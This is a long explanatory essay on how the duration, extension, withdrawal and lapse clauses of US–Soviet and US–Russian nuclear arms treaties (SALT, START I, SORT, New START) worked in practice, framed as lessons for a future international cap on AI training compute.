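# Treaty duration and extension clauses: START I, SORT, New START and its 2021 extension, and what they suggest for caps on AI training

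## The three treaties and the clauses that decide how long they last

START I, SORT and New START capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and of the Soviet Union, later Russia. Each had a fixed term. START I (the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) ran for its full fifteen years and ended in December 2009. SORT (the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or Moscow Treaty) would have run to the end of 2012, but New START replaced it in February 2011. New START had a ten-year term, which the two governments extended once by five years, and it ended on 5 February 2026 without an agreed replacement.

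A few clauses near the end of a treaty determine how long its cap lasts and what happens when it expires. An international cap on the computation used to train an AI model (a compute cap) would need such clauses too, and the nuclear treaties provide several decades of experience with them.

### What the treaties limited, and why

Strategic weapons are long-range nuclear weapons. *START I*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), defines a strategic warhead as a high-yield warhead on a long-range delivery system, meaning a land-based intercontinental missile, a submarine-launched missile or a strategic bomber. One missile can carry several warheads, so START I and New START set separate ceilings for warheads and for the missiles and bombers that deliver them. None of the three treaties limited short-range weapons, a gap that Washington tried to fill in 2020.

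The U.S. Department of Defense described the main American aim as greater stability in the nuclear relationship with Russia at much lower numbers of warheads and delivery systems. The reasoning is that each side plans against what it believes the other has, so without a ceiling and inspections to check it, planners assume the worst and build accordingly. NTI's *The End of New START* credits a series of treaties with helping to cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The treaties can't account for all of the cuts, because the United States and Russia both went well below START I's ceilings while it was still in force, though it didn't require them to. But the treaties did give each government a number the other had promised not to exceed, and START I and New START added a way of checking.

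START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles, at a time when each had 10,000 to 12,000 warheads (1991). SORT called for 1,700 to 2,200 warheads. New START's central limits were 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. *New START at a Glance*, a guide from the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy and research group, puts New START's warhead limit 74 percent below START I's. The comparison is rough because the counting rules changed. START I counted a set number of warheads for each type of missile, however many it carried, while New START's inspectors counted the actual number on a missile.

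The following dates come from NTI, the Arms Control Association and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*.

| Treaty | Signed | Entered into force | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 5 December 2009 | Its fifteen years ran out and the parties chose not to prolong it |
| SORT | 24 May 2002 | 1 June 2003 | 5 February 2011 | New START replaced it, almost two years before its planned end on 31 December 2012 |
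| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 5 February 2026 | A single five-year extension, agreed in 2021, ran out |

START I expired fourteen months before New START took effect. SORT was in force throughout, but its limit did not apply until the end of 2012 and it had no inspection system of its own. Inspections under START I stopped when the treaty expired, and *New START Treaty to Take Effect Feb. 5*, an article from the US military's news service, DVIDS, reported that neither country had hosted one since.

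The ceilings also applied for less time than the treaties' terms suggest. START I gave the parties seven years to make their reductions, then required them to stay within the final limits for eight. New START's central limits took effect on 5 February 2018, also seven years in, so they would have applied for only three years of its original ten-year term. The extension raised that to eight. SORT gave the parties until the last day of its planned term to meet its ceiling, so it included no period in which they had to stay under it.

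### The vocabulary of endings

Six terms cover most of what can happen to a treaty's term.

- A duration clause is the article that fixes how long a treaty stays in force. New START's set ten years.
- An extension clause lets the parties prolong a treaty on its existing terms. The United States and Russia used New START's in February 2021 to add five years.
- Supersession is the replacement of a treaty by a later agreement on the same subject before its term ends. New START superseded SORT.
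- Withdrawal is one party's lawful exit after a set notice period. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences.
- Suspension is a party's halt to carrying out a treaty that formally remains in force. Russia announced one for New START in February 2023.
- Lapse is the end of a treaty because its term ran out with no extension or successor in place. START I lapsed on 5 December 2009.

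Official writers do not always distinguish between a treaty lapsing and being superseded. The Congressional Research Service's account of SORT describes the treaty as having "lapsed" in February 2011, while *The New START Treaty* (2020), also from the Service, describes New START as superseding it. The event is the same, but the distinction is worth keeping because the parties remain under a limit after supersession but not after a lapse.

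Withdrawal and suspension are more easily confused. When President Putin announced Russia's suspension of New START in 2023, he insisted that "we are not withdrawing from the Treaty", but a Guardian headline the next day called it a withdrawal. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, records both the statement and the headline. Lawyers also call withdrawal "denunciation", and the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, treats the two words as one legal concept. The effect of withdrawal depends on the number of parties. A two-party treaty ends when either party lawfully leaves, while a treaty with fifty parties normally still binds the other forty-nine if one leaves.

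### How treaties end in law

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the general rules for how states make, interpret and end treaties. The United States signed it in 1970, but the Senate has never approved it. The State Department nonetheless regards many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the convention, according to the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014). American and Russian officials both use the convention's terms in their arguments.

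Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty can end, or a party can leave it, only as the treaty itself or the Convention provides. Article 54 says that a treaty ordinarily ends either under its own provisions or, at any time, by agreement of all the parties. A treaty that lapses ends under its own provisions. No party has to do anything on the final day, because the parties consented to the ending when they consented to the treaty.

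Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty with no provision on ending or leaving cannot withdraw unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the party must give at least twelve months' notice. New START explicitly allowed withdrawal on three months' notice.

Under Article 59 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty ends when all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject, provided either that they intended the later treaty to govern or that the two are so incompatible that the parties could not apply both at once. The incompatibility test is of little use for numerical caps, because a government that keeps to 1,550 warheads is also keeping under 2,200. Whether the later cap replaces the earlier one therefore depends on what the parties intended. It is better for drafters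 to state that intention in the text, as SORT's did when they provided that a later agreement could supersede it.

Article 57 follows the same pattern as Article 54, allowing the parties to suspend a treaty as its provisions allow or by the consent of all of them. Russia did not have American consent in 2023. Its Foreign Ministry instead used the language of two other articles, alleging that the United States was in "material breach" and that circumstances had fundamentally changed since 2010, and citing American policy over Ukraine.

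Article 60 lets one party to a bilateral treaty suspend or terminate it when the other commits a material breach. A material breach is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Article 62, which is narrower, lets a party rely on changed circumstances only if it did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations it still has to perform. A party may not rely on a change that its own breach caused.

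The United States rejected Russia's case for suspending the treaty. In January 2023 it had already found Russia in violation for refusing inspections and failing to convene the treaty's joint commission. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the suspension "legally invalid" and held that Russia remained bound. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications as countermeasures, but did not declare a suspension.

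Russia's argument from changed circumstances looks weak. The Foreign Ministry promised in the same statement to keep observing the numerical limits, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that events had radically transformed Russia's obligations under the treaty. The claim of breach depends on disputed facts, mainly whether American visa and travel restrictions had kept Russian inspectors out. The governments never settled that dispute.

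Suspension and termination also have different consequences. Article 72 frees the parties from performing a suspended treaty towards each other, but it leaves their other legal relations intact and obliges them not to obstruct a restart. Suspension does not extend a treaty's term, so New START still ended on the date set in 2021. After a termination, Article 70 releases the parties from further performance but does not undo the legal effects of what they have already done. Parties that destroyed silos under a cap may build new ones once it ends.

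### What happens if nobody agrees

Negotiators of a cap can let the limits run until a party withdraws, end them on a set date, or end them on a set date with an option to extend. Most treaties last indefinitely, according to the United Nations handbook. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines also lasts indefinitely. A member may withdraw by giving six months' notice and a full explanation of its reasons, but if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the fighting ends.

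Extension clauses vary. START I allowed any number of further five-year periods, while New START allowed at most five more years. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 2000, a council could add up to six years by a qualified majority, so no single member could block the extension. The Food Aid Convention of 1999 allowed extensions of up to two years at a time, and members could review the size of their commitments before each one began. They used the clause in 2002 and 2003. This comes close to combining extension with renegotiation, since the treaty continued while members could still change their commitments.

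The parties to a treaty can agree to amend it, so they can prolong it even if it has a fixed end date and no extension option. But under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment goes through the same forms of consent as a treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise. For an arms treaty in the United States, that can mean a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An extension clause gets this consent in advance, which makes the limits easier to prolong, but only for as many years as the clause allows.

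The most important feature of a duration clause is what happens when the parties fail to agree. A cap with no end date stays in force, and a government that wants to leave has to give notice, state its reasons and take the blame. A cap with an end date expires unless the government that wants to keep it gets the other's consent. An option to extend does not change this, because it has no effect unless the parties use it. In September 2025 President Putin proposed that both sides continue to observe New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that the United States had never formally replied. Because the treaty expired without any decision to leave, no American official had to defend one.

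Giving caps no end date would not guarantee that they last. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned medium-range ground-launched missiles, both had unlimited duration, and the United States withdrew from them in 2002 and 2019. A limit without an end date can also outlive its usefulness. NTI judges that START I's numerical ceilings quickly became outdated, while its inspections and data exchanges remained useful to the end. A fixed renegotiation point, a date on which limits end unless the parties agree on new terms, is attractive for this reason. The prospect of losing the cap is meant to make the parties negotiate. Whether it does depends on how much each side wants to keep the cap, and a government content with no limits can simply wait for it to expire.

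In *Duration and termination*, a chapter of a textbook on treaty practice, Anthony Aust warned negotiators not to leave these clauses until the end of the talks, because they can raise sensitive policy questions as well as technical ones. In a cap on weapons or computation, what happens by default when the term ends determines which government has to ask the other for something.

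## From SALT to START I: fixed terms and what happened when they ran out, 1972 to 2009

### A five-year freeze, 1972 to 1977

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to cap strategic weapons in 1972, through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). They called the result an "Interim Agreement" because both governments meant to replace it. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 26 May together with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Both took effect on 3 October, but the treaty had no end date, while the Interim Agreement was to last five years.

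The agreement froze missile launchers at roughly the numbers each side already had. Neither government could start building fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. The United States could increase its submarine launchers from 656 to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by retiring an older launcher for each new one. The freeze did not cover warheads or bombers, and it left out mobile land-based missiles because the two sides could not agree on them.

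Article VIII of the *Interim Agreement* (Aerospace Corporation copy, 2021) set the limits for five years "unless replaced earlier by an agreement on more complete measures". The parties promised to keep negotiating towards such an agreement, and either could withdraw on six months' notice. The agreement had no extension clause. An official commentary printed with the text describes it as a "holding action" that would give the negotiators time.

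To add pressure to the deadline, the head of the American delegation, Ambassador Smith, stated on 9 May 1972 that American "supreme interests could be jeopardized" if the two sides had no fuller agreement within five years, and that this would be grounds for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In effect, the United States made the end of the term a fixed point for renegotiation, with possible American withdrawal as the penalty for missing it. Congress had its own reason to want a quick replacement, since the freeze allowed the Soviet Union more launchers. In September 1972 it passed a resolution urging the president to seek a later treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits.

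The two sides did not finish SALT II by the deadline. Talks began in November 1972, and President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on a framework two years later. The negotiators then got stuck on cruise missiles and on whether the Soviet Backfire bomber counted as a strategic weapon. In March 1977 the new Carter administration proposed deeper cuts, which the Soviet Union rejected. By late September the two sides were close. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Foreign Minister Gromyko telling Carter that the work had entered "the home stretch", and on one of the main ceilings they were only 50 launchers apart, at 1,200 and 1,250. They needed another 21 months to finish the treaty.

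The Interim Agreement was due to expire on 3 October 1977. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* reports that on 23 September the United States declared it would continue to honour the agreement while SALT II was under negotiation, provided the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union made a similar announcement two days later. These announcements kept the limits in place, but they were political commitments that neither side could enforce. The United States also never carried out its 1972 threat to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

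Promises from the two governments could replace almost all of the expired agreement, because its limits required each only to refrain from building certain things. Each government checked the other with its own satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors or hand over data. Both also expected a new treaty soon, so the promises seemed temporary.

### SALT II, a treaty that never entered into force

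Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. It would have lasted through 1985. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981. Within that total, each side could have up to 820 launchers for land-based missiles with several separately aimed warheads, and up to 1,200 launchers for land-based and submarine-launched missiles of that kind combined. Those launchers and any bombers equipped with long-range cruise missiles could together number no more than 1,320.

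The negotiators used a shorter term for the questions they could not settle. A protocol, due to end on 31 December 1981, would have banned the deployment of mobile intercontinental missiles and of ground- and sea-based cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. After that date the treaty itself permitted mobile missiles, and the cruise missile limits would have ended unless a third round of talks, SALT III, replaced them. SALT III never took place. The shorter term made agreement easier in 1979 but left the contested limits dependent on later talks that nobody could guarantee.

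After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay consideration of SALT II, and the Senate never approved it. According to a Federation of American Scientists history of the talks, a government that has signed but not ratified a treaty still has a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. That duty is much weaker than an obligation to keep to each numerical limit.

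The two governments again relied on political commitments. Carter announced in 1980 that the United States would comply with SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. President Reagan had criticised the treaty, but in May 1982, before the START talks opened, he promised not to undercut either the expired Interim Agreement or the unratified SALT II if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He renewed the promise in June 1985 but added conditions, including that the Soviet Union actively pursue new agreements in the Geneva arms talks.

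Some evidence suggests that the promise affected what the United States did. In 1985 it dismantled a missile submarine, the USS Sam Rayburn, a step Reagan described as going "the extra mile". Each new Trident submarine added launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, so the United States had to retire older launchers to stay within the limits. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, of December 1985, complained that the United States was obeying the agreement "as if it were law".

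SALT II was due to expire on 31 December 1985, but the date passed without any immediate change. In April 1986 a White House spokesman, Larry Speakes, noted that the treaty would have expired by then and that the United States was still following the policy of June 1985 (*Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes*, 1986). Because the treaty had never entered into force, its expiry date did not by itself end the political commitment, and such a commitment has no fixed term unless its makers set one.

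### Why the United States stopped in 1986

On 27 May 1986, Reagan (1986) announced in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that the United States would base its decisions about strategic forces on the Soviet threat and "not on standards contained in the SALT structure". It would remain technically within SALT II until late in the year, when it would equip its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles. That aircraft would take the United States past the limit of 1,320, and Reagan said he would not dismantle anything to compensate. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, later sought approval for the details of the deployment in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, "thus passing out of technical observance of SALT II". The United States exceeded the limit before the end of the year.

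Under these promises, the Interim Agreement's limits lasted more than eight and a half years past their legal term, longer than the term itself. The two governments treated SALT II as a standard for about seven years, although it never had legal force.

Reagan's main stated reason for stopping was Soviet cheating. He said the mobile SS-25 was a second new type of intercontinental missile, when SALT II allowed only one. He also accused the Soviet Union of encrypting the data its missiles broadcast during tests, which made the treaty harder to verify, and of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. *National Security Decision Directive 260*, a presidential order published in the State Department's historical records, states that the United States would not accept "a double standard of compliance".

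The violations can't be the whole explanation, because Reagan had made similar accusations in 1984 and 1985 while still observing the limits. He also thought SALT II was a bad treaty. Its ceilings were well above what both sides had in 1979. For example, it allowed each side 820 launchers for multiple-warhead land-based missiles, when the United States had about 550 and the Soviet Union about 600. The treaty capped launchers but not total warheads, and by Reagan's count Soviet ballistic missile warheads had gone from about 7,000 to over 9,000 since the signing. In the same statement, he put Soviet forces "within a few launchers" of the 820 and 1,200 ceilings, which suggests that the Soviet Union had kept to those two limits while, by the American account, violating other parts of the treaty.

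High ceilings were easy to respect while both sides were building up to them. By 1986 the American bomber programme had reached the limit, and to stay under it the United States would have had to retire a weapon for every further B-52 it equipped with cruise missiles. Reagan was prepared to retire two old submarines that summer, but he said he was doing so on military and economic grounds and would have kept them if refuelling had been worth the money. The growing burden of compliance probably mattered at least as much as the accusations of Soviet violations, though the two are hard to separate because the American promise to respect the limits had always depended on Soviet conduct.

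The commitment was easy to end because each government decided for itself whether the other had shown equal restraint, and neither had to give notice or prove its accusations. Besides the violations, Reagan cited the lack of ratification and the passing of the 1985 date in his announcement. In place of the old limits, he offered a looser promise that the United States would not deploy more strategic delivery vehicles or more ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union.

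### START I's Article XVII

The START negotiators were working while this happened. The treaty they finished in July 1991 had a longer term than either SALT agreement, and it included an extension clause. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* gives the text. Paragraph 2 of Article XVII works as follows:

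- The treaty stays in force for fifteen years unless a later agreement on strategic weapons supersedes it.
- The parties must meet no later than one year before the fifteen years end, to consider whether to extend.
- If they decide to extend, the treaty continues for five years, again unless a later agreement supersedes it.
- They may add further five-year periods in the same way. The clause sets no maximum number.

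The treaty contains no explanation of its fifteen-year term, but the schedule of reductions makes a short term look impractical. Each side had to reduce to 9,150 warheads within three years, 7,950 within five and 6,000 within seven. A five-year term, like that of the Interim Agreement, would have ended two years before the final limit applied. Governments that must destroy silos and submarines also need a treaty that lasts long enough for them to believe the other side's reductions will hold.

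START I's extension provisions seem to respond to what happened in 1977, when the parties reached the end of a term with no agreed way to extend it, though the treaty does not mention that episode. The required meeting would at least keep the parties from overlooking the expiration date, but they only had to "consider" an extension. If they met and decided nothing, the treaty would end.

Article XVII also made it much easier to extend the whole treaty than part of it. The parties could extend all of it by agreement. Keeping only part of it required an amendment, which under Article XVIII had to be ratified, as the original treaty had been. The treaty's compliance commission could agree on additional measures to make the treaty work better, but Article XV gave it no power to set new ceilings.

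The Soviet Union dissolved five months after the signing. A protocol then made Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan parties in its place, because each had nuclear weapons on its territory. The treaty entered into force only in December 1994, so the deadline for the meeting on extension was December 2008.

### Why nobody extended it

American and Russian officials began to discuss the end of START I in mid-2006, more than three years before it expired. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* (2010) reports that neither side wanted to extend the treaty as it stood, because some of its provisions had begun to interfere with military programmes in both countries.

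By 2008, START I's counting rules were producing totals increasingly far from the real forces. The treaty counted every deployed missile and heavy bomber whether or not it carried nuclear weapons, so a B-1 bomber converted to conventional weapons still counted toward the limit of 1,600. An empty launcher counted as though it held a missile with its full set of warheads until its owner eliminated it by the treaty's detailed procedures. These rules had made sense when neither side could count the actual warheads on a missile and both worried about hidden ones.

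The two governments disagreed about what should come next:

- Russia wanted a new treaty with lower limits that would keep many of START I's definitions and counting rules.
- The Bush administration at first did not want a new treaty, though it was willing to continue some of the monitoring informally. In 2008 it accepted the idea of a treaty with monitoring provisions, but one that would resemble the much shorter SORT.

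Some Bush officials doubted that the United States needed a treaty at all, since it no longer planned its forces around a Russian threat. Critics of arms control outside the administration added that SORT had already gone beyond START I's reductions and that any limits on Russia would also restrict American forces. Senator Richard Lugar disagreed, arguing that losing START I would add to the distrust between the two countries and that other governments would take it as a sign that American non-proliferation policy was "adrift".

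The meeting deadline came when President Bush had only weeks left in office, after Barack Obama's election in November 2008. The parties had met several times in the last years of the Bush administration without agreeing to extend the treaty or settling how to replace it. In December 2008 the two sides agreed that they wanted a replacement before START I expired, and they left the work to the next administration. In April 2009 Obama and President Medvedev committed themselves to "new and verifiable reductions", and the talks resumed in May. That left about seven months to write and ratify a treaty, while START I had taken seven years to negotiate.

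The Congressional Research Service lists two other options the governments had. They could have extended START I for five years while they negotiated, or extended it and then amended the outdated parts. Neither option would have prevented a successor, because under Article XVII an extension ended as soon as a new treaty superseded the old one. An extension agreed in 2009 might have lasted only until New START took effect.

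But an extension would have kept every provision in force in the meantime, including the verification rules that Russia most wanted to end. The best-known of these rules applied to the missile plant at Votkinsk, which AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009) places about 580 kilometres north-east of Moscow. Under Article XI each party could keep permanent monitors at factories that made intercontinental missiles for mobile launchers. The United States had insisted on strict rules for these missiles because it doubted that satellites could count weapons that moved around a country as large as the Soviet Union. Up to 20 Americans at Votkinsk counted the missiles leaving the plant.

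Both countries formally had the right to station monitors in the other, but the United States had dropped its own plans for mobile missiles. The Moscow Times reported in *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On* that by 2009 Russia had no monitors in the United States, and that Moscow insisted a new agreement must allow no foreign monitors on Russian territory. Moscow's complaint about reciprocity is fair, but only Russia was still producing the weapons that the monitors were there to count.

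The second dispute was over telemetry, the data a missile broadcasts about its performance during a test flight. START I essentially required the two sides to share it, and Russia reportedly wanted to stop. Brookings's *The End of START* judged that Washington cared more about telemetry than about Votkinsk, and that the United States could probably find another way to count the mobile missiles.

So the United States wanted to keep START I's monitoring without some of its restrictions, while Russia wanted lower limits and familiar counting rules without the monitors. Under Article XVII, they could only extend the whole treaty for five years or let it expire. Russia also gained something from letting it expire, because the monitors then had to leave and the United States had to bargain for their return, which New START did not provide.

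Letting START I expire was also convenient for the American side because, unlike a successor treaty, it required no Senate vote. Congress could hold hearings and pass resolutions, but it could not stop the treaty from expiring.

### Fourteen months without inspections

In the last weeks, The Washington Times (2009) reported, negotiators worked intensively on a legally binding "bridging mechanism" to keep verification measures going until the new treaty took effect, but failed to finish it. According to AFP, citing media reports and experts, the United States had pushed to extend the inspections and Moscow had refused. The 20 American monitors left Votkinsk on Friday 4 December 2009, and START I expired at midnight.

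Obama and Medvedev issued a joint statement the same day, promising "as a matter of principle" to keep working together "in the spirit of the START Treaty" and to bring a new treaty into force as soon as possible (White House, *Joint Statement by the President of the United States of America*, 2009). The statement was weaker than the 1977 announcements, which had continued a specific set of limits, because it was only a general promise of cooperation without numbers or procedures.

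The following parts of START I ended with the treaty:

- **On-site inspections.** Inspectors could no longer visit bases at short notice to check that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty's data base gave for its type, or to check updated data about a site.
- **Permanent monitoring.** The count of new mobile missiles at Votkinsk stopped.
- **Displays for satellites.** Each side had been able to ask the other, seven times a year, to put mobile launchers or bombers at a chosen site out in the open within twelve hours. The roofs of the mobile launchers' shelters had to be open too.
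- **Data exchanges.** The parties no longer had to report the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of their strategic weapons.
- **Notifications.** The duty to report movements of treaty-limited weapons between declared sites ended, as did the notices about conversion, elimination and new types of missile.
- **Telemetry.** Neither side had to share its missile test data.

After START I expired, the United States and Russia could still photograph each other's silos, airfields and submarine bases by satellite. A 1988 agreement to notify each other of missile launches and a 1989 agreement to give notice of major bomber exercises were separate from START I, so they stayed in force. SORT did too, but it had no inspections.

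The SALT precedent was no longer useful at this point. In 1977 each government could keep to the old limits on its own by not building launchers, and could watch the other from space. Inspections require the host government to let inspectors in, and the inspectors need an agreed legal status while they are in the country. The negotiators wanted the bridging mechanism to be legally binding, and without it the inspections stopped even though both presidents said they wanted to cooperate.

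Most observers did not expect the gap to matter much. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Expiration of START Treaty Expected, No Reason to Panic* (2009) advised viewing the expiry in the context of a nearly complete successor. The Arms Control Association's *START Stalls; Talks Continue* describes widespread speculation that an agreement would come within weeks. On 18 December Obama said he was "confident" that the two sides would finish in a timely fashion, and Medvedev said he hoped they would finish quickly.

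The United States and Russia finished the text in March 2010 and signed New START in April, four months after START I had lapsed. Ratification took almost ten more months, so most of the gap between the treaties came after negotiations had ended. A five-year extension of START I would have covered the whole gap, while a temporary arrangement lasting only until signature would have left the ratification period uncovered.

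The military consequences of START I's expiry seem to have been small. Both countries were already far below the treaty's ceilings, and each had fifteen years of data and inspections. That knowledge loses value as forces change, though, and Russia was still producing mobile missiles that the United States could no longer count at the factory. The gap would probably have been more dangerous if the successor treaty had failed.

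## SORT, 2002: a treaty that ended on the day its limit fell due

SORT remained in force after START I lapsed, but its only limit applied on the last day of its term. This design resulted from American reluctance to sign a treaty at all.

In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would reduce its "operationally deployed" strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next decade, whatever Russia did. He thought a handshake would be enough. President Putin wanted a treaty modelled on START I, with a limit of 1,500 warheads and a duty to destroy the missiles and warheads each side took out of service. The Congressional Research Service reports that Pentagon officials opposed any binding limit, while Secretary of State Colin Powell favoured one because he believed it would help Putin with critics at home. Senators Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms also pressed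 the White House to submit any agreement to the Senate as a treaty. By March 2002 Bush had accepted that "there needs to be a document that outlives both of us". Russia got a binding treaty and in exchange dropped most of the terms it had wanted.

### The text

Bush and Putin signed the treaty in Moscow on 24 May 2002. It is three pages long, against roughly 300 for START I. The Public Papers of the Presidents' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2002) give all five articles:

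- **Article I** obliges each side to reduce its strategic warheads so that "by December 31, 2012" the total "does not exceed 1700-2200". Each side chooses its own mix of weapons within that total.
- **Article II** records that START I "remains in force in accordance with its terms".
- **Article III** sets up a Bilateral Implementation Commission, which must meet at least twice a year.
- **Article IV** provides for ratification, keeps the treaty in force "until December 31, 2012", and allows the parties to extend it by agreement or supersede it earlier. Either side may withdraw on three months' written notice.
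- **Article V** requires the parties to register the treaty with the United Nations.

Only the upper figure in Article I has any effect. A side with 1,500 warheads would comply, and so would one with exactly 2,200.

The treaty does not define a strategic warhead. Article I refers to statements the two presidents made in late 2001, so each government could apply its own definition. Powell told the Senate that American negotiators had proposed a detailed definition but failed to get it accepted. The United States counted the warheads on missiles in their launchers and the nuclear weapons at its heavy bomber bases, apart from a few spares. It left out warheads in storage and the missiles of the two submarines it expected to have in overhaul at any time. In July 2009 American forces counted as 5,916 warheads under START I's rules, while a State Department report of about the same date put the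 operationally deployed total, which used this narrower count, at 2,126.

SORT was easier to leave than START I or the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Those treaties required six months' notice and a finding that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised the withdrawing party's supreme interests, while SORT required three months' notice and no reason. The United States had asked for 45 days' notice and a right to exceed the limit briefly without withdrawing. The Congressional Research Service explains that the final text did not need these provisions, because either side could exceed the limit at any time before the treaty's last day.

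### A ceiling for one day

Suppose one side had 4,000 warheads on 30 December 2012. It would not have violated the treaty, because Article I set no limit for any earlier date than 31 December, and SORT had none of START I's interim limits. If it got down to 2,200 by 31 December, it would have complied in full. On 1 January 2013 the treaty would have expired, and that side could have put the other 1,800 warheads back on their missiles.

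Taking 1,800 warheads off missiles and bombers would need far longer than a day, so nobody would have followed exactly this schedule. More realistically, a government could have kept 4,000 warheads until 2011, removed 1,800 over the last year and started returning them in January 2013. That would also have met every obligation. The government could even have avoided the limit altogether by giving notice of withdrawal before the end of September 2012, since the withdrawal would then have taken effect before 31 December.

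Whether the limit applied for even one day depends on how one reads "until". If the treaty ended as 31 December began, the limit would never have applied. Powell, though, told senators that the treaty would go out of effect on that date "having on that date hit the limit", and his critics also assumed the limit would hold for the day.

A breach would have been almost impossible to punish. A government can normally respond to a violation by suspending or ending the treaty, but if one side had discovered on 1 January 2013 that the other had kept 3,000 warheads, SORT would already have expired.

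SORT also let both sides keep the weapons they removed. START I had required the parties to destroy launchers, so much of its effect would outlast its term. Senator Richard Lugar described watching the demolition of a Russian missile silo in 2002, with the pieces left on the ground so that American satellites could confirm it. Under SORT, a government could move a warhead from a missile into storage and keep the missile in service. According to Biden, the Bush administration expected to make about three-quarters of its reductions this way, and could return many of the warheads to service in months, weeks or even days. A limit that applied for only one day would still have done some lasting good if it had required the weapons to be destroyed, but because SORT allowed them to be stored, it could have left both arsenals as they were.

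### The argument in the Senate

Biden, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked at the first hearing in July 2002 "how binding will it be in practice?", since the treaty would expire on the first day its limit took effect. The committee's *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction* (2002) records the question and Powell's replies.

The criticism had sharpened by the time the full Senate debated the treaty. James Jeffords of Vermont said that the reductions would last "for only 1 day" and that the administration had wasted Russia's willingness to make deeper cuts and destroy warheads (Congressional Record, 5 March 2003). Biden complained that the treaty set no benchmarks for progress and no agreed definitions, which left "lots of room for quarrels" over compliance in 2012. He also found the withdrawal clause odd, because a government with no obligations until the final day would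 have little reason to leave. The next day, Carl Levin of Michigan said that the two sides had to reach the required level "just at a moment in time" (Congressional Record, 6 March 2003).

Specialists outside the Senate agreed with them. Arms Control Today, the Arms Control Association's magazine, pointed out that because the treaty set no interim deadlines, the cuts had to be in effect only on the day it expired. Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called SORT a "good-faith treaty" but warned that without further steps it would become "irrelevant at best—counterproductive at worst".

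Hardly any of these critics wanted the Senate to reject the treaty. Biden thought that rejection would damage relations with Russia and rule out agreements on multiple-warhead missiles and short-range weapons in the near term. The Senate approved the treaty by 95 votes to 0 on 6 March 2003. The Russian parliament put off its own vote because of the war in Iraq, as Kucia reported in *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays*, and approved the treaty in May.

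The administration's main reply was that the United States and Russia would have made the cuts without a treaty. Bush wrote to the senators, in the U.S. Senate's *The Moscow Treaty* (2002), that he preferred to reduce together with Russia but had been prepared to do so alone. Powell said more bluntly that "what we are doing in this treaty we were going to do anyway." On this view, neither side needed a legal obligation to make the cuts, so how long the obligation lasted mattered little.

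Powell also defended the treaty's dates. The United States had to retire 50 Peacekeeper missiles, take four Trident submarines out of nuclear service and decide on further steps, and he thought ten years was a sensible time for both countries to do such work. Nobody could forecast which states might threaten the United States by 2012. Because the country no longer made new warheads, it wanted to keep the old ones in case of a technical fault or a new enemy. The two sides could extend the treaty if they still wanted a ceiling in 2012. He expected them to reach their final numbers well before then, and advised the senators not to "focus so much on that particular day".

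Powell was largely right about the reductions. By mid-2009, three and a half years early, the United States was already under 2,200 warheads by its own count, and the State Department reported that Russia was also on course. But Biden had asked what would keep the two sides at that level, and Powell answered only that they would probably want to stay there. The treaty was hardly necessary if that was enough to keep them there, and a limit that applied for only one day could not do so if it wasn't.

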